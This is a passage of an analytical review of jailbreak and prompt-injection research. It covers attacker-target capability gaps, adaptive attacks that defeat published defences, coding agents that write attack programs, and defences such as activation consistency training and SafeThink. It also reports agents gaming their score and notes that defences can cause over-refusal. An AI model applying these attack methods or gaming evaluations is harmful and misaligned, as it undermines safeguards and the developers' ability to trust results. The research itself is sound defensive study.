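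"Foreshadow" is the better word because this experiment had four attackers from the same period, and one of them mostly failed. Documenting a regression would require testing successive generations of attackers against a fixed set of older targets and finding that success rose from one generation to the next.

The term is also confusing because no model's alignment gets worse in the process it describes. The old target would still give the same answers to the same messages, but it becomes less safe in practice because better attackers write different messages. Hagendorff and colleagues contrast their finding with the expectation that more capable models will be easier to align, but both can be true. A new model could resist jailbreaks better than its predecessor and also be better at jailbreaking that predecessor.

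The attacking models agreed to attack, which is another alignment failure in the experiment. The researchers argue that developers should train models to refuse the attacker role as well as to resist jailbreaks. That could help with models that companies host themselves, but it does less for open-weight models, because users can retrain them to stop refusing.

### Measuring the capability gap

If safety depends on how an attacker compares with its target, the difference in their capabilities matters. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) measured this difference across more than 600 attacker-target pairs in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. They first retrained 22 open-weight models to remove their refusals, so that unwillingness to attack would not look like inability. The 29 targets kept their safety training and included closed models such as o3 and Gemini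 2.5 Pro.

They measured capability by score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering 14 fields from law to physics. The attackers' scores ranged from 0.15, not far above guessing, to 0.62. They tested each pair on the first 50 HarmBench requests, using up to four attacks with about 25 tries per attack. The four attacks were PAIR, TAP, PAP (which rewrites a request using different forms of persuasion) and Crescendo (which leads a conversation gradually towards the harmful request). For each pair, they kept the success rate of the best attack.

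An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its MMLU-Pro score, with a rank correlation above 0.84. The highest success rate against a target declined gradually as the target's score rose toward 0.62, the strongest attacker's score, and fell quickly beyond that point.

Differences in safety training could also explain the steep fall. Nearly all the targets above 0.62 were closed commercial models, which may have had more safety training than the open-weight ones. The researchers' separate curves for each target avoid this problem, because the target's safety training stays the same while the attacker changes.

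Conversation gave no clear advantage in this comparison. With similar numbers of tries, Crescendo, a conversational attack, generally did worse than PAIR and TAP, though it did better on some of the more robust targets. Panfilov and colleagues attribute its earlier reputation to the use of GPT-4 as the attacker. In a compatible result, Zhang and colleagues found that how an attack generates its prompts explained most of the variation in success, and that how it revises them or decides when to retry mattered less.

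### One prediction from the curve

Equal differences in exam score do not mean the same thing everywhere on the scale, so Panfilov and colleagues convert each score p to its logit, ln(p / (1 − p)). The capability gap is

δ = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score).

It is zero when the two are equal and negative when the target is more capable. The predicted success rate is then

success = 1 / (1 + e^−(kδ + b)),

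an S-shaped curve with two numbers fitted for each target. The slope k determines how much a better attacker helps, and b determines the success rate at equal capability.

For Llama 3.1 8B, which scored about 0.41, the fitted values are k = 1.45 and b = −0.43. The strongest attacker, Qwen2.5 72B, scored 0.62, so

δ = ln(0.62 / 0.38) − ln(0.41 / 0.59) = 0.490 + 0.364 = 0.854

kδ + b = 1.45 × 0.854 − 0.43 = 0.81

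success = 1 / (1 + e^−0.81) ≈ 69%.

An attacker equal to the target would succeed on 39% of requests, and Vicuna 7B, which scored 0.21, would succeed on 14%. Some of that difference is because weak attackers sometimes failed to write a prompt in the required format, which the researchers counted as a failed attempt.

The same calculation for other targets shows how much b varies. For an attacker scoring 0.41, a gap of −1 corresponds to a target scoring about 0.65, and a gap of −2 to one scoring about 0.84.

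| Target | Predicted success at equal capability | At a gap of −1 | At a gap of −2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 95% | 66% | 17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77% | 42% | 14% |
| o4-mini | 72% | 45% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39% | 13% | 3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.6% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

These figures are predictions from fitted curves, and some are rough. Every attacker was weaker than o4-mini, so the o4-mini figure at equal capability is an extrapolation, and the curve for Llama 2 fits poorly. But the spread in the first column is too large to dismiss. An equally capable attacker would break Qwen2.5 32B on nearly every request and Llama 2 7B on almost none.

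Panfilov and colleagues attribute the early Llama models' resistance to jailbreaks to their safety training. That training also made Llama 2 refuse harmless requests. Both a large capability gap and safety training can therefore protect a target, but a developer controls safety training more directly.

### A forecast for human attackers

The researchers use a median curve to predict how a human attacker will fare against future models. They give the human a fixed MMLU-Pro score of 0.898 and conclude that human attacks will become less effective as models pass that level.

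The curve implies that success drops, but the size of the drop is uncertain. The paper gives the median curve as k = 1.73 and b = −0.79, which would mean 31% success against a target as capable as the human. Yet the median b is 1.23 for the targets in its table that the forecast includes. The −0.79 may instead be the capability gap at which success reaches 50%, in which case the curve would predict 80% success at equal capability.

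Human attackers also adapt. When a trick works on one request, they reuse it on the next, as the paper acknowledges, and they can get help from capable models.

Franco's 2026 results fit part of this account. The attackers were uncensored open-weight models of about 30 billion parameters, presumably much less capable than the Claude models they attacked. Across TAP and PAP, they succeeded on 5.76% of attempts against Opus 4.8, 2.72% against Fable 5 and 8.19% against Fable 5.1. These low rates fit the curve for weak attackers, and Panfilov and colleagues never saw a success rate above 20% at the largest capability gaps. But attacks succeeded most often against the newest target, Fable 5.1, which would be unexpected if resistance improved steadily with capability. Franco used a newer attacker against Fable 5.1, so a narrower gap may account for some of the difference.

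### Capability, thinking time and persuasion

The capability-gap experiment shows that a better model makes a better attacker, but not whether the same model attacks better when it thinks for longer. A model's capability comes mostly from training and is fixed by the time an attacker downloads it, while the attacker can change how long the model thinks for each message. All 22 attackers came from the Llama, Vicuna, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families and were not reasoning models, and the researchers did not ask them to reason step by step in the exam.

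The two are linked, though, because thinking can raise a model's exam score. Given a higher MMLU-Pro score, the formula predicts more successful jailbreaks, but applying it this way assumes that points gained by thinking help an attacker as much as points gained by training. No experiment here tests that assumption, and the PAIR results give some reason to doubt it.

The number of attempts also matters. In *GPT-Red* (2026), an attacking model that was no longer being trained succeeded more often as it made more queries to the target. This gain doesn't require a better model or longer thinking before each query.

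The kind of capability may matter as well. The attackers' success correlated most strongly with their scores on the social-science subjects in MMLU-Pro, among which Panfilov and colleagues include psychology, health and philosophy. Correlations with science and engineering scores were weaker. The researchers suggest that good attackers rely on psychological insight and persuasion, and that developers should test models for these abilities before release.

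That is a reasonable precaution, but the evidence for the explanation is thin. Better models score higher on nearly everything, so all the correlations were high, and a multiple-choice psychology exam doesn't measure persuasion. In the conversations that Hagendorff and colleagues studied, 84.75% of the attackers' messages used flattery or built rapport, but the attackers' instructions had suggested these tactics, so the figure is little evidence of what reasoning models would do without that suggestion.

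If jailbreaking a model in conversation depends mainly on persuasion, an attacker might gain little from the long reasoning that helps with mathematics, and more from a few sentences of reasoning about why the target refused. Varying one attacker's reasoning budget while keeping the number of turns fixed could show where the benefit levels off.

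## Attackers that learn from a defence, and training against them

The attackers described so far adjusted their prompts to the target's replies, but the attacking model stayed the same. An attacker can also respond to a new defence by studying it, training a model against it or having a coding agent rewrite the attack. This affects how much weight the evidence on thinking deserves, because most experiments that compared long with short thinking, or thinking on with thinking off, used prompts that nobody had adjusted to the target.

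### Why a fixed test overstates a defence

Suppose a developer collects 100 known types of jailbreak and trains a model until 95 of them never work, while the other five always do. A test that picks one type at random for each request gives an attack success rate of 5%. An attacker who goes through the types in turn succeeds by the 96th try at the latest, and one who has learned which five work succeeds on the first. The test measures an average over attacks:

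fixed-test rate = average over attacks a of Pr(success | a).

The attacker is interested in the best attack available:

adaptive rate = maximum over attacks a of Pr(success | a).

A defence can reduce the average attack success rate to almost nothing without lowering the maximum across attack types. Real attackers can also invent types that the test does not include. Developers often train on the same kinds of attack that the test contains, so the success rate falls most on the attacks they measure.

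In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tuned an attack to each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. The most resistant, a filter called PIGuard, failed 71% of the time. Circuit breakers, which had partly withstood the scored search by Sabbaghi and colleagues, failed on every request.

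MELON, one of the 12 defences, was easier to beat when the attack was designed with knowledge of how it works. MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless dummy task in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the model makes the same tool call in both runs. An automated search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about this design and 95% of the time with full information.

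None of the 12 defences consisted of longer thinking, so these results don't show that longer thinking would fail too. Nasr and colleagues also put no tight limit on the attacker's computation, because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much effort that took. But their result is a good reason to discount the success rate reported for any defence, including longer thinking, if it was measured only on a list of old prompts.

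### Coding agents that rewrite the attack

Fitting an attack to a defence used to take a skilled person. *Claudini* (2026) describes an attempt to automate the work with coding agents, mostly Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code. The agents did not write jailbreaks themselves. They wrote and improved the programs that search for them, in a loop:

1. The agent reads the code and results of earlier methods.
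2. It proposes a new variant and writes the program for it.
3. It runs the program under a fixed limit on computation.
4. It reads the results and starts again.

The agent started with 33 published methods, including GCG and many of its descendants. Nearly all of the work was white-box.

The researchers' main experiment used a task with no harmful content. They drew ten tokens at random, and the goal was to find a 15-token input that would make the model produce exactly those ten. Random text has no meaning for a method to exploit, so only a better search procedure improves the result. The score is a loss that falls as the model becomes more likely to produce the ten tokens, similar to the loss that guided the search by Sabbaghi and colleagues.

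The agent ran 100 experiments on three small models, and the researchers switched models when progress stalled. For comparison, they gave Optuna, a standard program for tuning settings, 100 trials on each of 25 published methods. Optuna's best loss on Qwen2.5-7B was 1.41. The agent beat that by its sixth experiment and reached 0.12 by its 82nd. On random texts that neither had seen, the agent's method had a loss of 0.27, and the best method tuned by Optuna had a loss of 2.24.

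The agent's method had a smaller lead on other models. Its loss averaged 1.85 across five models, compared with 2.51 for the best tuned method. Several older methods did better than it on Llama 2 7B, one of the agent's three practice models, and an untuned published method beat everything the agent had produced on Gemma 2 2B. The tuned methods may have been at a disadvantage outside Qwen, since Optuna tuned them only on Qwen.

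The researchers then used the new methods for prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model that Meta had trained to ignore instructions planted in its data. The attacker had to make the model write a fixed word instead of doing the user's task. The agent's best method succeeded on all 50 tasks, and the best tuned baseline on 41. The agent had never worked on this model, its relatives or prompt injection. Its advantage came from searching better in general, which a developer can't anticipate by training on examples of past injections. In a separate run, the agents' methods got past an open-weight safeguard model from OpenAI more often than any existing method did.

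The agent improved on years of published work in 100 experiments, mostly by recombining that work. Its best method merged parts of earlier variants, which came from published attacks, and the agent then tried 46 different settings. New ideas were rare, and most were ways of getting a stuck search moving again. When the researchers gave Opus 4.6 only GCG instead of the whole library, its best loss rose from 0.12 to 2.12, which is worse than Optuna's. GPT-5.5's rose from 1.06 to 6.03. Both agents still had internet access, and Opus used it to find another published method. A good collection of existing attacks therefore accounts for much of the result.

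The agents also found ways to improve the score without improving the attack. Late in one run, Claude began trying many random starting points and reusing its earlier solutions, which reduced the loss on the practice task but did not help on new requests. GPT-5.5 found that it could put the target text in the input. Anyone who uses such agents to test a defence needs held-out cases and a person to read the solutions.

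*Claudini* recommends treating this kind of automated attack as the minimum that a new defence must survive. That is practical for open-weight models, but a method that needs a model's internal values can't run directly on a closed model. The study doesn't compare agents that think more with agents that think less, so it provides little evidence about the value of the attacker's reasoning itself. It does show that an attacker can use computation in advance, by having an agent do the research once and produce a program that can then attack other models without the agent.

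### Updating the attacker during the attack

In PAIR, the attacking model learns about the target only by reading its own failed attempts, and it retains none of this after the conversation ends. *Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used test-time training (TTT) to change the attacking model's weights during the attack.

In this black-box attack, a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, writes eight prompts in each round for a harmful request. The target answers them, and the program gives each answer a graded score. It then adjusts a small set of weights added to the attacker to make it more likely to write prompts like those that scored best. After 15 rounds, or 120 prompts, the program erases the added weights and moves to the next request.

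The main comparison is with the same model writing the same number of prompts without updates. Hu and colleagues tested both on 200 HarmBench requests, using three methods of generating prompts. The table shows success rates averaged over the three methods.

| Target | PAIR | TAP | Frozen attacker, 120 prompts | Updated attacker, 120 prompts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3 8B | 13.0% | 8.5% | 63.5% | 76.3% |
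| gpt-oss-20b | 9.7% | 5.2% | 42.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 14.0% | 24.5% | 70.2% | 86.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.3% | 20.7% | 47.2% | 63.7% |

Overall, updating raised the success rate from 55.9% to 72.4%, and it helped in all 12 combinations of target and prompt generator. One of the three generators had already been trained as an attacker, and it gained as much as the others. So learning about a particular request and target provides a benefit beyond that of general attack training.

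The frozen attacker needed about 17 times as many prompts to match the updated one in the one setting where the researchers measured this, and they don't claim that the figure holds for other targets. The updated attacker also broke between 23% and 69% of the requests that the frozen one had failed on. That range somewhat overstates the benefit of updating, because the prompts are random and a second run of the frozen attacker would also have broken a few of those requests.

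The low figures for PAIR and TAP are less informative. PAIR did far better against Llama 3 8B in tests by Sabbaghi and colleagues, so its success rate evidently depends heavily on the attacking model and on how successes are counted.

The classifier that decided whether an attack had succeeded also supplied part of the score that the attacker trained on, so the attacker might have learned to raise the classifier's score without succeeding more often. Hu and colleagues checked this for one of the three generators by rejudging the answers with a different model, and the updated attacker stayed ahead. The budget of 120 counts only attack prompts. It excludes the further calls in which the target model grades its own answers, which supply another part of the score.

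The gain from updating the attacker depends on the whole method. On Llama 3 8B, the updated attacker scored 66% with the simplest generator, and the frozen one scored 49%. Most changes to a single component lowered the updated attacker's score to between 46% and 56%.

During the attack, the extra computation went into training Qwen2.5-7B, which is not a reasoning model, rather than into reasoning before each prompt. An attacker with a fixed amount of computation can therefore use it in at least three ways: to try more prompts, to reason longer about each prompt, or to train the model that writes them. Training the model clearly beat trying more prompts here. Nobody has yet compared training with longer reasoning using the same amount of computation.

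### Two ways to train against a disguise

Developers can also train their models against attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* warns that training on a fixed set of attacks tends to fail. In research on image classifiers, adversarial training gave meaningful protection only when the developer searched for new attacks on the current version of the model throughout training. Even then, the protection covers only the kinds of attack included in the search. OpenAI's training of GPT-6 Astra against an automated attacker is an example of this kind of training in a language model.

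Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, tried something cheaper on five open-weight reasoning models. They started from the fact that a model usually refuses a harmful request when someone states it plainly. Each training example pairs a plain harmful request with a jailbreak version of the same request. The aim is to make the model treat the second like the first. The researchers compared two ways of doing this:

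- **Output training** (bias-augmented consistency training, or BCT). They record the original model's thinking and answer for the plain request, then train the model to write the same text when it receives the jailbreak version.
- **Activation training** (activation consistency training, or ACT). They record the original model's internal values for the plain request, then train the model to have the same values when it receives the jailbreak version.

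Activation training compares the values only at the last few tokens before the model starts to think, usually about six. These tokens mark the end of the user's message and the start of the reply, so they are identical in both versions. The training minimises

the sum of |h_new(jailbreak) − h_old(plain request)|²

over those tokens and all the model's layers, where h stands for the internal values of the new and the old model. A second term keeps the values for ordinary harmless instructions where they were.

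Output training has to cover hundreds or thousands of tokens of thinking per example, while activation training covers none. Activation training also differs from deliberative alignment, which teaches a model what to write while it thinks. It is meant to determine whether the model refuses before the thinking begins, which makes sense if refusals are mostly fixed that early. Neither output training nor activation training can help with a request that the original model accepts in its plain form.

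Shah and colleagues used only about 100 pairs per model, with jailbreaks from PAIR, plus 100 harmless instructions. Their fixed test used 98 new harmful requests, each with one jailbreak prompt written in advance. For a second test, they trained an attacker, Qwen2.5-7B, by reinforcement learning on 15 requests, then ran it on those and 85 new ones. The attacker had eight conversations per request, with five attempts in each, and a request counted as broken if any of the 40 attempts worked.

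They trained a separate attacker from scratch against each version of each model, including the defended ones. This was essential because an attacker trained only on the original model would have been another fixed test that didn't adapt to the defences.

| Model | Test | No defence | Activation training | Output training |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Fixed | 12.2% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Trained attacker | 94% | 1% | 1% |
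| Qwen3-8B | Fixed | 62.6% | 0.0% | 18.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Trained attacker | 100% | 0% | 30% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Fixed | 63.2% | 2.4% | 51.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Trained attacker | 100% | 14% | 36% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Fixed | 73.5% | 11.2% | 14.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Trained attacker | 88% | 33% | 57% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Fixed | 30.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Trained attacker | 97% | 0% | 15.3% |

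GPT-OSS-20B also appeared in the earlier comparisons, where thinking helped it against older jailbreaks. A developer who saw only the fixed test would have thought it fairly safe. The trained attacker succeeded on 94% of requests, even though the model could think before every answer. Either kind of training reduced that to 1%.

Activation training protected the other four models against the trained attacker better than output training did. Gemma remained the weakest, and the attacker still succeeded on a third of requests.

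### How much of the gap is learning?

The rise from 12.2% to 94% mixes two changes, because the fixed test allowed one attempt per request and the trained attacker had 40. If each attempt had an independent 12.2% chance of success, 40 of them would give

1 − (1 − 0.122)^40 ≈ 99.5%.

More attempts alone could therefore explain the whole rise. They probably don't explain all of it, because real attempts aren't independent, but an untrained attacker with 40 attempts would have been a better comparison. The fall from 94% to 1% does not have this problem, since the attacker had the same number of attempts before and after the defence.

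The prompt injection tests in the same paper separate learning from repetition much better. Shah and colleagues used the same two methods to train the five models to ignore planted instructions, then measured how often an attacker could make a model begin its answer with a specified word. The fixed rate in the table is an average over four standard kinds of injection. The trained attacker had eight attempts per task.

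| Model | Activation training: fixed | Activation training: trained attacker | Output training: fixed | Output training: trained attacker |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 39.3% | 37.0% | 27.6% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7% | 59.3% | 2.5% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.2% | 63.0% | 1.0% | 80.6% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 2.0% | 96.3% | 3.1% | 98.1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 34.2% | 49.5% | 17.8% | 42.6% |

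If each attempt against Qwen3-8B after activation training had an independent 0.7% chance of success, at least one of eight would succeed about 5.5% of the time. The trained attacker succeeded 59.3% of the time. Repetition can't explain that difference, so the attacker must have learned to write better injections than the standard ones. Both methods had reduced the success rate of the standard injections on this model almost to zero, but one of them gave almost no protection against the trained attacker.

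The good results on jailbreaks don't carry over to prompt injection, where the best defended model still failed on 37% of tasks against a trained attacker.

### Was the trained attacker strong enough?

With activation training on GPT-OSS-20B, the fixed prompts succeeded on 4.5% of requests with a single attempt each, while the trained attacker succeeded on 1% with 40 attempts. This is odd, because an attacker that had learned well should have done at least as well as a list of old prompts.

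The likely reason is that the attacker had nothing to learn from. Reinforcement learning makes successful behaviour more common, so it needs some successes, or at least some attempts that come closer than others. If the target refuses everything in the early rounds, all the attempts score about the same and the attacker hardly improves. The judge in TAP had the same weakness. Each attacker also had only about 1,800 attempts during training. A persistent attacker could begin with prompts known to work, or practise on weaker targets first, as Yin, Jin and colleagues' attacker did.

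Which requests the attacker practises on also matters. On Phi-4-reasoning after output training, the attacker broke 10 of the 15 requests it had practised on but only about 5 of the 85 new ones. Someone who wants help with a particular crime can practise on that request, and Red-TTT automates this. For that attacker, 67% is a better estimate of the success rate than the 15.3% in the table, although 15 requests is a small sample. Activation training did better here too, as the attacker broke none of the 15 on any model except Gemma.

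Activation training used a fixed set of about 100 jailbreaks per model, and three of the five models then resisted a new attacker almost completely. This may not contradict the warning about training on fixed attacks. Circuit breakers, which also work by changing a model's internal values, looked strong too until Nasr and colleagues attacked them with more effort. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that attacks they did not test, such as white-box attacks, may succeed. The 1% is a good result against one moderately strong attacker, and others should now try to break the defence.

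### Refusing whatever the thinking says

Another experiment in the paper shows that the defended models depend little on their thinking. The researchers took jailbreaks that had worked on an original model and copied the thinking that led it to comply. They then replaced the defended model's own thinking with this text and had that model write the answer.

After activation training, every model refused at least 98% of the time, whereas most of the models followed the borrowed thinking and complied after output training. When the researchers also added the first sentence of a compliant answer, Qwen3-8B with activation training still refused all 82 requests. The attacks that write the start of a model's reply or fill its thinking with other material should therefore have less effect on such a model, though the researchers didn't test them.

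This defence is for a reasoning model, but it hardly uses reasoning. It also risks refusing harmless questions. If the model mistakes a harmless question for a disguised harmful one before it starts to think, it may refuse even after working out in its thinking that the question is harmless.

The most important missing figure is therefore how often the models refused harmless requests after jailbreak training, which Shah and colleagues do not report. The nearest evidence comes from a different experiment, in which they took the average change that activation training had made to the internal values and added it to the original model. At a moderate strength, Qwen3-8B refused 61% of jailbreaks and no harmless prompts. At the strength that made it refuse every jailbreak, it also refused 21% of harmless prompts. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B refused 56% of harmless prompts at the strength that stopped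 nearly all jailbreaks. These results come from artificially altering the original models, and the trained models may behave better or worse.

This training may make the model refuse harmless requests. Ri and colleagues found that training Qwen3-8B on STAR-1, another small set of safety examples, sharply raised over-refusal. The harmless instructions used in the training here were ordinary ones and included no questions that resemble a jailbreak. A real chemistry teacher's question may look much like one from somebody who only claims to teach chemistry, and the training gives the model no examples of the difference.

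The paper reports that activation training lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, by 2.7 to 7.9 points, while output training lowered them by 0.4 to 2.4. GPT-OSS-20B lost the most, falling from 83.1% to 75.2% with activation training and to 80.7% with output training. Since both methods cut the trained attacker's success rate to 1% on that model, output training looks like the better choice there.

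### Correcting the first steps of thinking

A developer who can't retrain a model can still steer its reasoning while it runs. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) tested one such method, SafeThink, on six open-weight reasoning models that accept images.

A separate safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, scores each step of the model's thinking as the model writes it. If the score is below a threshold, the program discards the step, inserts a short instruction to think safely, and has the model write the step again. In tests on three of the models, most of the benefit came from corrections in the first one to three steps, which again fits with refusals being determined early.

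The researchers compared SafeThink with other ways of changing a model's thinking. The table shows average attack success and average accuracy on MathVista, a set of math problems with pictures.

| Defence | Attack success | MathVista accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 44.0% | 63.5% |
| No thinking | 31.1% | 54.4% |
| Very short thinking | 31.8% | 53.0% |
| Safety reminder at the start of the thinking | 31.8% | 60.9% |
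| SafeThink | 5.3% | 63.5% |

SafeThink also added little delay. Over the five models with published times, the average answer took about 7.9 seconds instead of 7.6.

Two of the supporting experiments show what extra computation can do for a defender. In the first, the researchers had a model write up to 20 versions of the next step and kept the one that the classifier rated safest. On three models attacked with harmful pictures, even the best of 20 stayed below the safety threshold. With the corrective phrase, two versions were enough to reach it. The second experiment compared different phrases. Those that mentioned safety brought the model's thinking above the threshold, while those that only told it to think again did not. For these models, more samples or more thinking achieved little until a phrase directed the thinking towards safety.

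The success rates need some caution. Ghosal and colleagues counted an attack as successful if either the thinking or the answer was harmful in any of three tries. SafeThink removes thinking that a safety classifier flags as unsafe, so part of the improvement comes from how they counted successes. They also chose the phrase using samples from the same four benchmarks that they used for testing. The MathVista results show that SafeThink preserves mathematical performance, though a stricter threshold lowered one model's mathematics score from 65.0% to 61.4% because SafeThink then interrupted harmless thinking. They did not test harmless questions that sound dangerous, so the rate of over-refusal is unknown here too.

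SafeThink was tested only on fixed collections of attacks, and an adaptive attacker could target at least two parts of it, the classifier and the reliance on early steps. Nasr and colleagues got past three of the four filters they tested more than 90% of the time, though those filters read prompts or answers, not thinking. In the attack by Zhao, Fu and colleagues, the model thinks at length about something harmless before it reaches the harmful request, so a program that corrects only the first three steps might find nothing to correct. Running the classifier to the end of the thinking would close that gap, and training an attacker against the complete system could show whether that is enough.

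## What an attack costs and what a defence costs

Most of the experiments so far count tries, but one try can take far more work than another. Ehghaghi and colleagues measured the computation behind three attacks on small open-weight models. The attack that only filled in templates used the least computation in every case.

### Counting operations instead of tries

Their unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication. A TFLOP is a trillion of them. When a model with N parameters processes L tokens, it performs about

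2 × N × L

operations. A model with 7 billion parameters that writes a 250-token answer therefore uses about 3.5 TFLOPs.

Each attack could query the target up to ten times per request, and it stopped at the first success. For each query limit from one to ten, Ehghaghi and colleagues calculated two numbers:

- **Risk:** the share of requests that the attack had broken by then.
- **Compute:** the average number of operations per request up to that point, including requests that the attack never broke.

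The risk-compute curve plots risk against compute. The compute to 50% risk is the average compute used at the lowest query limit where the attack succeeds on at least half the requests. If the attack doesn't reach half within ten queries, the figure is infinite.

The three attacks were GCG, which needs the target's weights; PAIR, which rewrites failed prompts; and a set of eight fixed templates, from which the program picks at random. A GCG step is expensive because it tests 128 candidate strings and also calculates a gradient, which counts as about three more passes through the model. On a 7-billion-parameter target with 100 tokens of input, that comes to

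131 × 2 × 7 billion × 100 ≈ 183 TFLOPs.

The table shows the compute to 50% risk in TFLOPs on 200 HarmBench requests, with the success rate after ten queries in brackets.

| Target | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20.0 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 8.2 (99%) |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 173.7 (81%) | 33.9 (97%) | 13.4 (98%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 399.7 (73%) | 38.9 (97%) | 22.8 (94%) |
| Tulu 3 8B, base | 59.3 (100%) | 11.2 (100%) | 9.2 (100%) |
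| Tulu 3 8B, after SFT | never (31%) | never (42%) | 52.4 (50%) |
| Tulu 3 8B, after DPO | 521.2 (52%) | 79.9 (75%) | 40.9 (67%) |
| Tulu 3 8B, after RLVR | 503.6 (54%) | 72.4 (79%) | 25.7 (90%) |
| Qwen3 4B | never (36%) | 31.3 (98%) | 21.2 (86%) |
| Qwen3 4B SafeRL | 189.0 (67%) | 44.8 (75%) | 24.5 (83%) |

To break half the requests on Qwen2.5 7B, GCG used about 18 times as much computation as the templates, and PAIR used 1.7 times as much as the templates. PAIR sometimes broke more requests in the end, but the templates needed less computation to break half of them on all nine targets.

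The exact ratios between the three attacks are uncertain, but their order is more reliable. The judge has 8 billion parameters and reads at least 1,800 tokens on average, so by the paper's own formula a single verdict takes about 29 TFLOPs, which is more than the table gives for the whole template attack on Qwen2.5 7B.

The result also provides little evidence about attackers that reason at length. PAIR's attacking model was Qwen2.5 7B, which is not a reasoning model and was instructed to return only the new prompt. If a model of that size generated 5,000 reasoning tokens before each prompt, the reasoning alone would use about 70 TFLOPs per try, nearly twice the total PAIR needed to break half the requests. Such an attacker would be worth running only if it needed far fewer tries.

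None of these attacks needed much compute. A full run of templates or PAIR on 200 requests took half an hour to an hour on one graphics card, or 9 to 18 seconds per request. GCG took one to three minutes per request. An 18-fold difference matters mainly to someone who wants thousands of answers.

### Size and training

GCG needed 20 times as much compute to reach 50% risk on the largest Qwen2.5 model as on the smallest. Most of that increase comes from the larger model having about 15 times as many parameters, which makes each GCG step take about 15 times as much compute even if the model is no harder to break. The fall in GCG's success rate from 99% to 73% is better evidence that the larger model was harder to break. For template attacks, the compute needed rose only 2.8-fold and the success rate barely changed.

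A larger model also costs its owner about 15 times as much to run on every ordinary request. Making the template attack 2.8 times as expensive would not justify that cost on its own, but developers have other reasons to build larger models.

The Tulu 3 results avoid this problem because all four versions are successive training stages of one model, so they have the same number of parameters. The base model has only learned to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to copy good answers, direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it to favour the better of two answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains it on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result.

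Supervised fine-tuning made the model much harder to break, but each later stage undid some of that gain against template attacks. After the last stage, a template attack needed about half as much computation as after fine-tuning and succeeded on 90% of requests instead of 50%. Developers also use reinforcement learning on checkable tasks to produce reasoning models, and Yong and Bach found that broadly similar training reduced safety much more.

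A 50% success threshold can hide differences between attacks that fall below it. After supervised fine-tuning, neither GCG nor PAIR reached 50%, but PAIR still gained about seven times as much success as GCG per unit of computation.

Qwen3 4B SafeRL is a version of Qwen3 4B with extra safety training by reinforcement learning. The training helped clearly against PAIR and slightly against templates, but it made the model more vulnerable to GCG, whose success rate after ten steps rose from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues point out that the safety training used attacks in ordinary language, while GCG finds strings unlike anything in that training. This could explain why the training didn't protect against GCG, but not why it made the model easier to break.

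The benefit was also uneven across subjects. Breaking the SafeRL model with templates took about five times as much computation for harassment as for cybercrime. On cybercrime and illegal activities, templates succeeded more often per unit of computation against the SafeRL model than against the original. The extra training helped least where an attacker might have the most to gain, which a developer would miss by looking only at the average.

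Ten queries is a short test, particularly for GCG, which usually runs for hundreds of steps. GCG might well reach 50% with a longer run on a model where it "never" did so here. No target had more than 8 billion parameters, and no attack was adapted to a defence. When the researchers developed GCG strings on Qwen2.5 0.5B and tried them on Qwen3 8B, the success rate rose quickly and then levelled off at 15%, so more computation on the smaller model would probably have added little.

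### Who pays for the target's thinking?

Ehghaghi and colleagues charge the attacker for everything: the attacking model, the judge and the target's own answers. The targets' answers averaged 180 to 320 tokens, so these models were not thinking at length. If the same method were applied to a target that thought for 5,000 tokens before a 250-token answer, the target's part of the bill would be

(5,000 + 250) / 250 = 21

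times as large. The model would look much more robust on the compute axis even if the thinking had not prevented a single jailbreak.

Charging attackers for the model's thinking is realistic, since someone who runs an open-weight model pays for the compute it uses, and companies generally bill API customers for thinking tokens. But it mixes two effects that a developer needs to separate. Thinking can make each attempt less likely to succeed, and it can also make each attempt more expensive. The second effect doesn't depend on how well the model reasons, and a developer could get it by raising the price.

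Honest users pay the higher price too. Besides the attacker's extra effort and the rate of over-refusal, a full account of a reasoning defence therefore needs the number of extra tokens that the model writes for everyone else. *TRACE*, a 2026 paper by Miah, Anika and colleagues, reports all three. (It is a different paper from the test of guardrail models with the same name.)

### Two defences that reason

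TRACE is a defence against jailbreaks spread over several turns of a conversation. Before each reply, the model lists signs of manipulation so far, weighs an innocent reading against a hostile one, and gives a risk score from 1 to 5. The score determines whether the model answers fully, answers cautiously or declines. The main comparison is with STAIR, an earlier defence that also trains a model to reason about safety before it answers. Both defences were applied to Llama 3.1 8B, which does not normally write out its reasoning before answering.

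To measure effort, Miah and colleagues divide the attacker's average budget per request by the success rate. This gives a cost per successful jailbreak, and the index is

cost per success with the defence / cost per success without it.

Suppose an attack on the undefended model takes 2 turns on average and succeeds 80% of the time, so the attacker needs 2.5 turns per success. If a defence raises the average to 6 turns and cuts the success rate to 20%, the attacker needs 30 turns per success, and the index is 30 / 2.5 = 12.

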